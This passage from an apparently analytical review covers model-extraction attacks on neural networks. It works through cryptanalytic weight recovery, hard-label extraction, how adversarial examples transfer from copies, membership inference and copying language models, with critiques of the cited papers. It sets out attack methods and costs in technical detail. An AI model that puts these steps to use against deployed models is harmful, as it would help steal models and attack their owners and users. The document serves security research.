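The attacker now knows where the crease is, but the unit could be $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ or $\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$, with $z = x_1 - 2x_2 + 1$. Both bend by the same amount in the same place and differ only by a linear term, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = z$. In a larger network the other units could supply that term, so the attacker can't tell which function the unit computes from measurements close to the crease.

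Jagielski and colleagues look for a base point at which every unit's weighted sum is zero, and for a direction that changes only one of those sums. Both exist when the hidden layer is narrower than the input and its rows of weights are linearly independent. In the example, $(-1, 0)$ is a base point, and a step of $(1, 0)$ raises $z$ by 1. The output is 7 after a step forward and 1 after a step back, the same as at the base point. The unit is therefore on in the forward direction, and $z$ has the right sign.

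The paper's text omits the bias here. It describes the base point as one where the weights alone give zero, such as $(0, 0)$ in the example. But the outputs at $(-1, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$ are 1, 7 and 13, so a step in either direction changes the output and the test is inconclusive. The weighted sums must be zero at the base point with the biases included. The successful experiments suggest that the mistake is in the text, not the program. In a follow-up, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) start from the tested unit's own critical point, which avoids the problem.

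For the output layer, the attacker can reuse answers she already has. In the example, they give $a + c = 7$ and $c = 1$, where $a$ is the outgoing weight and $c$ the final constant. The copy is

$$\hat f(x) = 6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 2x_2 + 1) + 1.$$

This is the same function as the victim's, with the factor of 2 moved from the hidden unit to the output. For a larger network, she solves the corresponding equations by least squares, which also reduces the effect of small errors.

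For a network with $d$ inputs and $h$ hidden units, the whole attack takes on the order of $dh$ queries, nearly all of them to recover the weights. Because the hidden layer has $dh$ weights, Jagielski and colleagues conclude that no attack without extra information can reduce the number of queries by more than a constant factor.

### Results on digits and photographs

Jagielski and colleagues trained five networks of each size on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and compared each copy's labels with the victim's on 10,000 test images. The "with repair" column shows results for a modified attack that trains part of the copy.

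| Parameters | Victim's accuracy | Fidelity, direct attack | Fidelity, with repair | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | 94.3% | 100% | – | 150,000 |
| 25,000 | 95.6% | 100% | – | 300,000 |
| 50,000 | 97.2% | 100% | 100% | 600,000 |
| 100,000 | 97.7% | 99.98% | 100% | 1.2 million |
| 200,000 | 98.0% | – | 99.95% | 2.4 million |
| 400,000 | 98.3% | – | 99.31% | 4.8 million |

The attack uses about 12 queries per parameter at every network size. Extracting the smallest network, which has 16 hidden units, takes about as many queries as the smaller ImageNet attack, whose victim model was 15,000 times larger.

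As with trained copies, a better test is whether the copy repeats the victim's mistakes. A victim with 100,000 parameters gets about 230 images wrong, and its copy disagrees with it on 2, so the copy repeats nearly all of the mistakes. The result for 400,000 parameters is weaker than it looks, because the copy could fail to repeat up to four in ten of the victim's mistakes. That victim gets about 170 images wrong, and its copy disagrees with it on 69.

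On CIFAR-10, the direct attack reached 100% agreement for victims with fewer than 200,000 parameters and over 99% for larger ones. The victims' accuracy was only 29.2% to 45.9%, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.75% for the CIFAR-10 victim in the training experiments. This low accuracy makes the agreement more convincing, since two inaccurate classifiers would not be expected to agree this often unless one was a copy of the other. It also shows that the method was still far from working on a model worth stealing.

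### Repairing the biases by training

The direct attack becomes less accurate as networks get larger because about one slope measurement in 10,000 is wrong, which gives a network with 100,000 weights around ten wrong ones. The attacker computes each unit's bias from its weights, so a wrong weight also makes the bias wrong. Because the bias affects every input, even a wrong weight on a pixel that is black in every digit does harm. The least-squares step then fits the output layer to a faulty hidden layer.

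The repair keeps the hidden weights fixed and uses gradient descent to learn the whole output layer and a correction to the hidden biases. For a network with 128 hidden units, this leaves fewer than 1,500 numbers to learn instead of 100,000. This is a good compromise because it leaves little room for training to arrive at a different function. However, the attacker now needs suitable training images, which the direct attack does not require.

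The paper says the repair raised the fidelity of the worst copy, of a network with 128 hidden units, from 80% to 99.75%, which is hard to reconcile with the results above. On MNIST, a network with 128 units has 100,000 parameters, and the direct attack averaged 99.98% over five networks of that size. A single copy at 80% would have lowered the average to 96% or less. On CIFAR-10, a network with 128 units has 393,000 parameters, and the paper reports over 99% there too. The 80% must come from a run that the tables leave out, so the tables are the safer guide to what the repair achieves.

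### Measuring outputs instead of labels

Label agreement on test images is a loose check on an attack that aims at functional equivalence. Carlini and colleagues therefore introduced a stricter measure. A copy $\hat f$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-functionally equivalent to $f$ on a set of inputs $S$ if

$$\Pr_{x \in S}\big[\,|f(x) - \hat f(x)| \le \varepsilon\,\big] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The outputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on all but a fraction $\delta$ of the inputs. When $\varepsilon = \delta = 0$ and $S$ contains every possible input, this is the 2020 taxonomy's definition of functional equivalence.

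Jagielski and colleagues applied the measure to the earlier attack and to their own improved version, using single-output networks trained on images of digits. For $\delta = 10^{-9}$, they compared the outputs of the victim and the copy on a billion random inputs. For $\delta = 0$, they used an upper bound on the maximum error because computing the maximum exactly is NP-hard.

| Hidden units | Attack | Queries | $\varepsilon$ for $\delta = 10^{-9}$ | $\varepsilon$ for $\delta = 0$ | Largest weight error |
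|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Jagielski and colleagues | $2^{18.2}$ | $2^{3.2}$ | $2^{4.5}$ | $2^{-1.7}$ |
| 32 | Carlini and colleagues | $2^{19.2}$ | $2^{-28.8}$ | $2^{-27.4}$ | $2^{-30.2}$ |
| 128 | Jagielski and colleagues | $2^{20.2}$ | $2^{4.8}$ | $2^{5.1}$ | $2^{-1.8}$ |
| 128 | Carlini and colleagues | $2^{21.5}$ | $2^{-26.4}$ | $2^{-24.7}$ | $2^{-29.4}$ |

The older attack's outputs could be off by as much as 23 for the smaller network and 34 for the larger one. The newer attack's bounds are about 6 billionths and 40 billionths, but it needs two to two and a half times as many queries.

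The copy can make these errors and still agree with the victim on nearly every label, because a label depends only on which logit is largest. If the victim's two highest logits are 12 and 5 and the copy's logits for the same classes are 10 and 6, both of the copy's logits are wrong but its label is right. The error measure also captures extreme cases, while the test set contains only images of digits. A few inaccurate weights hardly affect the average precision of the hidden weights, which Jagielski and colleagues put at 23 bits, but they can cause a huge error on an input with large values in the positions those weights multiply.

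Carlini and colleagues describe $S$ in two ways, so it is unclear how unusual those inputs were. In their introduction, $S$ contains all inputs with values between 0 and 1. In their results section, it contains all inputs of length less than 784, which is 28 times the length of a completely white image. Output errors grow with the size of the input, so the second definition makes the older attack look worse than it would on inputs that resemble pictures. Even so, a weight error of about 0.3 is large. The 2020 attack achieved excellent fidelity on digits, but on these networks it did not achieve the functional equivalence claimed in the paper.

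### Deeper networks

With several hidden layers, the attacker must work out which layer each critical point belongs to. She also loses direct control over a unit's inputs, because they are now the outputs of other units, about half of which are off at any time. Errors also accumulate. According to Carlini and colleagues, an error of $10^{-6}$ in the first layer becomes $10^{-4}$ in the second, which can be enough to ruin the third. They extracted networks with up to three hidden layers by correcting each layer before moving on to the next. The largest network had about 4,000 parameters. Finding the signs took exponential time when a hidden layer was wider than its input.

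*Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) describes the work that followed. Canales-Martínez and colleagues (2024) found the signs of the weights in polynomial time and reported success on a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 256 units and 1.2 million parameters. But they assumed that the attacker already knew every weight except for its sign. Foerster and colleagues (2024) showed that recovering the weights up to sign was the real bottleneck. On a digit-recognition network with eight layers of 16 units, their implementation recovered 6 of the 16 units in the fourth layer after 36 hours, even though it was given the earlier layers.

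Liu and colleagues then carried out the whole attack on trained networks with eight hidden layers of eight units. They recovered 99.7% of the weights that matter in an MNIST network and 99.9% in a CIFAR-10 one. These percentages are misleadingly high, because most of the weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover. In layers five to eight of the MNIST network, the attack recovered between 85% and 93%. The missing weights affected the output on about a quarter of inputs. On the remaining 73 to 75%, the copy's output was within 0.04% of the victim's. With 16 units per layer, the attack failed at the seventh layer for lack of precision.

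All of these attackers know how many layers the victim has and how wide they are. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, do without this knowledge by trying one width after another until the equations fit. They identified every architecture they tested. The largest, a digit-recognition network with two hidden layers of 64 units and about 55,000 parameters, took between 8 and 14 million queries, depending on the method, and at most two and a half hours. Hiding the architecture therefore gives little protection to networks of this size.

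### Labels only

The 2020 paper says a model's owner can restrict what a query reveals by perturbing the probabilities, withholding some of them, or returning only the most probable class. Jagielski and colleagues say that such measures break their direct attack. Carlini and colleagues say the same of their own attack, and add that an owner could try to detect it in progress.

Returning only the label no longer fully protects a network. In September 2026, Ito, Miura and Todo extracted trained networks from labels alone (*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*). The networks classified digits or clothing and had four or six hidden layers of 16 units. The attack follows the boundary between two labels to find where it bends, because a hidden unit switches on or off there. It recovered every unit except those that are on for at most 1% of random inputs.

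The copies gave the same labels as the original networks on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 random noise inputs. A classifier may give much of the noise the same label, so high agreement could be easy to reach. The recovered weights are better evidence, because after rescaling, every hidden unit's weights were within $10^{-5}$ of the true ones. The logits can't be copied exactly in this setting, since multiplying all of them by the same positive number changes no label.

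The attack still needs far more queries when the scores are withheld. Networks with four hidden layers took about 5 billion queries each, and those with six took about 100 billion, which would take more than three years at a thousand queries a second. The six-layer networks required over seven million queries per parameter, compared with 12 in the 2020 attack, although part of the increase comes from their greater depth. Deeper networks could be harder still to extract because some units almost never switch on or off, as Ito and colleagues had shown in their earlier paper.

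The attacks by Liu, Shen, Ito and their colleagues all assume precise computation, so their success is little evidence that such attacks would work on a victim that adds noise to its answers. If the noise is new for every query, an attacker can repeat the query and average the results, but reducing the noise by a factor of a million takes a trillion repetitions. Repeating a query doesn't help if the same input always gets the same noise.

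Low-precision arithmetic, which owners often use anyway to save time and memory, poses a similar obstacle. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* explains that 16-bit numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.001 apart. A small change in the input may therefore leave the output unchanged, in which case the attacker can't measure the slope. So far, researchers have completely extracted only small, fully connected networks, though the same paper mentions new work by Coqueret and colleagues on networks that are not fully connected.

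## Why agreement with the victim matters for later attacks

A faithful copy is mainly useful for planning further attacks. To change an image so that a classifier misreads it, an attacker needs to know how each pixel affects the classifier's scores. If she can only send queries, she has to estimate this by trial and error. With a copy on her own computer, she can calculate it exactly, as often as she likes and without the owner noticing. She then sends the altered image, called an adversarial example, to the victim. If it fools the victim too, it has transferred.

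Jagielski and colleagues argue that more adversarial examples transfer from a copy with higher fidelity. Whether a given example transfers depends on the two models' decision boundaries, the places where their predictions change.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the input is a single number. The victim labels inputs below 0.50 "cat" and inputs above it "dog", while the copy switches at 0.40. The attacker moves a cat input from 0.30 to 0.42. The copy now labels it "dog", but the victim still labels it "cat", so the attack fails. If no natural inputs lie between 0.40 and 0.50, the copy still has 100% fidelity on natural data, because the two models agree on every natural input.

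The same gap doesn't prevent transfer in the other direction. A dog at 0.55 has to drop below 0.40 to fool the copy, which is low enough to fool the victim too. A larger change also helps, since moving the cat to 0.52 fools both models. A copy with perfect fidelity on test data can therefore have any transfer rate from 0 to 100%, depending on the inputs and on how much the attacker may change them.

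Functional equivalence does guarantee transfer, because anything that changes the copy's answer also changes the victim's. But the attacker only needs the models to agree on her original inputs and on the altered ones. Jagielski and colleagues recognise this, saying that such an attacker would care about fidelity on perturbed data. Later work often drops that condition. *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023) reasons that a high-fidelity copy should have a similar decision boundary and therefore a high transfer rate. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) treats fidelity on test samples as a measure of how precisely the attacker has replicated the boundary, but the copy in the example above has perfect fidelity by that measure even though its boundary is in the wrong place.

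### The 2020 transfer test

Jagielski and colleagues tested transfer from the copies whose weights they had computed directly and then repaired by training. They used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts all the pixels in the direction that most increases the copy's error, while keeping each pixel within a set distance of its original value. They ran 20 steps, with a limit of 0.1 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10. Every extracted network, from 50,000 to 400,000 parameters, had a transfer rate of 100%.

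This is expected from copies that are nearly equivalent to their victims. Transfer evidently doesn't require exact equivalence, since the MNIST copy of the largest network still disagreed with the victim on 69 of 10,000 test images.

However, the test has no comparison group. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that transfer between different models ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, so a network trained on the same digits without querying the victim might also have done well. Jagielski and colleagues give no transfer rate for such a network or for their trained copies. Their closest figure is the agreement of at most 73.6% on adversarial examples in the Fashion-MNIST experiment, but they computed those examples on the victim, not the copy. The 2020 paper therefore shows that transfer is excellent at the highest fidelity, but not how it changes at lower fidelity.

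The 100% figure is also somewhat ambiguous. The paper's conclusion calls it fidelity on the adversarial examples, which would require the victim to give the same wrong answer as the copy, but transfer usually requires only that the victim's answer change.

### Transfer from trained copies

Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, measured fidelity and transfer on the same copies. Their attacker sees only labels. She starts with 100 images, trains a copy, uses it to make new inputs, asks the victim to label them, and repeats this for up to 102,400 queries. The researchers compared four ways of making the new inputs. They then used each finished copy to compute adversarial examples from 1,000 test images, changing each pixel by up to a quarter of its range.

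Untargeted transfer is the share of these images for which the victim's predicted label changes. Targeted transfer is the share for which the victim predicts a wrong label chosen in advance. The figures below are for victims that are ordinary neural networks.

| How the attacker makes new queries | MNIST: agreement on test images | Untargeted transfer | Targeted transfer | Fashion-MNIST: agreement on test images | Untargeted transfer | Targeted transfer |
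|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts in brightness | 83.4% | 25.2% | 6.6% | 72.8% | 63.5% | 12.1% |
| Small steps away from the current label | 87.0% | 12.0% | 1.0% | 78.7% | 73.3% | 24.3% |
| One larger step away from it | 96.1% | 52.7% | 11.4% | 77.5% | 84.0% | 27.9% |
| Steps towards a random other class | 98.4% | 71.2% | 50.3% | 80.7% | 85.5% | 53.7% |

On both datasets, the copy with the highest fidelity also has the highest transfer rates. This also holds for the CIFAR-10 copies, though these were all poor. But differences in fidelity poorly predict how much transfer rates differ. Between the last two MNIST copies, agreement rises by 2.3 points while targeted transfer more than quadruples. The Fashion-MNIST copies are all less faithful than the MNIST ones, yet attacks made with most of them transfer better, presumably because a change of this size turns one item of clothing into another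 more easily than it turns one digit into another.

How the copies were trained probably explains much of the jump in the last row. The attacker in that row makes her queries with the same targeted method, step count and maximum change that Moshruba and Parsa later use to test transfer, so her copy has already learned how the victim labels such inputs. This corresponds to sending queries into the gap in the one-dimensional example.

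The experiments on spiking networks provide a cleaner comparison. Units in a spiking network communicate through brief pulses, and this victim converts each pixel's brightness into random pulses, so the same image can get different labels on different occasions. On MNIST, an attacker who asked about each image once reached 90.3% agreement on test images and 1.9% targeted transfer. When she asked five times and kept the most common label, agreement was 90.2% but targeted transfer rose to 12.0%, about the same as for the ordinary victim under the same attack. Transfer increased sixfold with no change in test-set fidelity. (Untargeted transfer rose too, from 24.5% to 63.6%, but that measure also counts the victim's random changes of mind.)

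Targeted transfer is generally the more convincing measure. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that untargeted tests with large changes, 16/255 per pixel in that paper, can overstate how well attacks transfer. Moshruba and Parsa allowed larger changes, up to 64/255.

Other results for trained copies vary widely. *Black-Box Dissector* (Wang et al., 2021) tested copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier with almost the same maximum change as the 2020 paper. Copies made with the older Knockoff Nets method had success rates between 43% and 63%, depending on their architecture, while one made with ActiveThief, another method, reached only 16%. In contrast, *ES Attack* (2020) reports that adversarial examples from its trained copies worked about as well as those computed on the victim itself. The victims and attacks differ too much to plot these results on one curve of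 transfer against fidelity.

The literature has few such curves partly because researchers often report only some of the measures. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and recommended that work aimed at transfer also report accuracy and fidelity. An attacker can also improve transfer without a more faithful copy. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* describes computing examples that fool several models at once, which makes them more likely to fool another model.

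### Finding out what the victim trained on

Jagielski and colleagues mention two other uses of a faithful copy but test neither. One is membership inference, working out whether a particular record, such as a patient's scan, was in the victim's training data. Models are often more confident about records they were trained on. Jagielski and colleagues say a copy helps if it closely replicates the victim's confidence, but their fidelity figures measure only agreement on labels.

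Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) returned to the subject in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, a paper on distillation. They trained teacher models on private data and student models on the teachers' answers about other data. The attacker could examine only the student, which had never been trained on the private records. She trained 100 teacher-student pairs, about half with a given record in the teacher's data and half without, then checked which group the real student resembled more closely.

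On average, attacking the student revealed less about the teacher's training data than attacking the teacher directly. But for 5% of the CIFAR-10 images, the attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points. In one case, the student's predictions on ten other images revealed with 73% accuracy whether a picture of a red parrot had been in the teacher's training data, compared with 50% for guessing. Only two of the ten images were birds, but the other eight had similar red hues.

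A student can't contain more information about the private data than the teacher's answers did, but the researchers found that the attack worked better on the student than on the answers alone. Training a copy apparently makes the information easier to find. They say this applies to model extraction, though they did not compare students of different fidelity.

Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, come closer to testing the claim about confidence. They trained ten models to match the victim's confidence, with extra weight on the correct class and the most likely wrong class, then trained them further on selected records to see how membership changes the scores. On CIFAR-10, the attack identified 3.42% of the images the victim had trained on when it wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the images the victim had not. The best earlier attack found 1.84%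 and needed 256 models trained without imitating the victim. Ordinary distillation did not help, since an attack that used it found 0.90%, compared with 0.94% for a similar attack with independently trained models. So imitation helps if it preserves the right details, but the attacker still has to query the victim about each record, and the attack misses most members.

Language models leak in a similar way. *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (2025) tested six distillation methods, and all of them passed some privacy risk from teacher to student. Lu (2026), in *Leaky Students*, studied student models that learn from a teacher's feedback on text the students generate, when the teacher has access to sensitive records. Its attack scored a record from that set higher than an outside record 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both studies concern distillation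 by a model's owner, not theft.

### Looking inside the copy

The other untested use is inspecting the copy's internal representations, the values its hidden units compute. These can reveal attributes unrelated to the task, such as the sex of the person who wrote a review. *Extracted BERT Model Leaks More Information than You Think!* (2022) describes such an attack on services built on BERT, a publicly available language model. The attacker trains a copy on the service's output probabilities, then trains a second model to predict demographic details from the copy's representation of a text.

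But the representations belong to the copy and may differ from the victim's. If the attacker starts from the public BERT weights, some of what she finds may come from those weights. *Distilled Circuits* (2025) points out that a student can reproduce its teacher's predictions through different internal mechanisms. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) addresses this by training the student to match selected parts of the teacher's internal computation, but someone who can only send queries cannot see those parts. Inspection is more reliable when the attacker has computed the weights directly. For networks with one hidden layer, the copy's hidden units are then the same as the victim's, except for their order and scale.

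### Agreement on average and on individuals

Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, question whether fidelity is a good way to judge a copy. They argue that many copies can match the victim about equally well and still make different predictions for the same person. One of their tests, ACSIncome, uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They found pairs of high-fidelity copies that disagreed on up to 10% of people. Measures of how evenly the models treated Black and white people also varied from copy to copy.

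They extracted one copy per attack and dataset and, rather than repeat the attack, generated thousands of variants by randomly switching off between 1% and 10% of the copy's units, a technique called dropout. These variants are all close to a single copy, and repeated attacks might produce copies that differ more or less than the variants do.

The 10% is also less surprising than it sounds, because two copies that each agree with the victim on 91% of people can disagree with each other on up to 18%. Baltz and colleagues also report the share of people for whom at least one variant gives a different answer. On a set of chest X-rays, this share exceeded 70%, although fidelity stayed near 96%. But the share grows with the number of variants. If 5,000 variants each changed the answer for a random 0.1% of people, more than 99% of people would be affected. The disagreement between pairs of variants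 is better evidence, and on the X-rays it stayed below 4.4%.

Their argument is strongest against treating high fidelity as proof that the extracted model is equivalent to the victim, which the 2020 definitions already rule out. They leave open whether adversarial examples transfer equally well from all the variants, which matters most for reconnaissance.

*Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) raises a more practical objection. Of two victims with the same architecture, the more accurate one yielded copies with higher fidelity, because it made fewer mistakes for the copy to match. The paper therefore also measures the share of the victim's mistakes that the copy repeats:

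$$\frac{\text{fidelity} - \text{share of inputs both models get right}}{1 - \text{victim's accuracy}}.$$

On this measure, a perfect mimic scores 100% and a flawless classifier scores zero, however high its fidelity.

### Fidelity for language models

Two language models can give the same answer in different words, so counting identical labels no longer works. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* measures fidelity with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the words of two texts in context. It measures capability separately, as average accuracy on six sets of questions. The victim was Llama-3.3-70B, the copies started from the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, and each attack used 1,000 queries.

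| Attack | Average accuracy | Fidelity (BERTScore) |
|---|---|---|
| SODA | 61.12% | 0.338 |
| SeqKD | 61.10% | 0.337 |
| Model Leeching | 61.05% | 0.073 |
| QEDKS | 59.10% | 0.349 |
| LoRD | 57.41% | 0.289 |
| GAD | 55.80% | 0.148 |

The accuracy and fidelity rankings differ mostly because of Model Leeching, whose copy solves the problems without sounding like the victim. The other attacks with good accuracy also have good fidelity, and QEDKS has only a small lead in fidelity. BERTScore can't show whether a copy repeats the victim's mistakes, since a right and a wrong answer may differ by one word. More queries did not reliably help, and with 10,000 queries the fidelity of SeqKD and SODA fell sharply.

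Researchers compare agents by the steps they take as well as their final answers. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) trained a model on the work of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the similarity between their tool use rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while the model's similarity to DeepSeek R1, an unrelated model, fell slightly. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared a coding agent with its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and suggests that closer imitation could improve the student's success rate. The evidence is thin, since successful attempts shared 20.4% of the teacher's tool-use patterns and failed ones shared 19.3%.

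The attacker in the language-model benchmark wants a smaller model with the same capabilities, so her motive is closer to theft than to reconnaissance. An attacker doing reconnaissance would need to know whether prompts that mislead the copy also mislead the victim, which the benchmark doesn't test.
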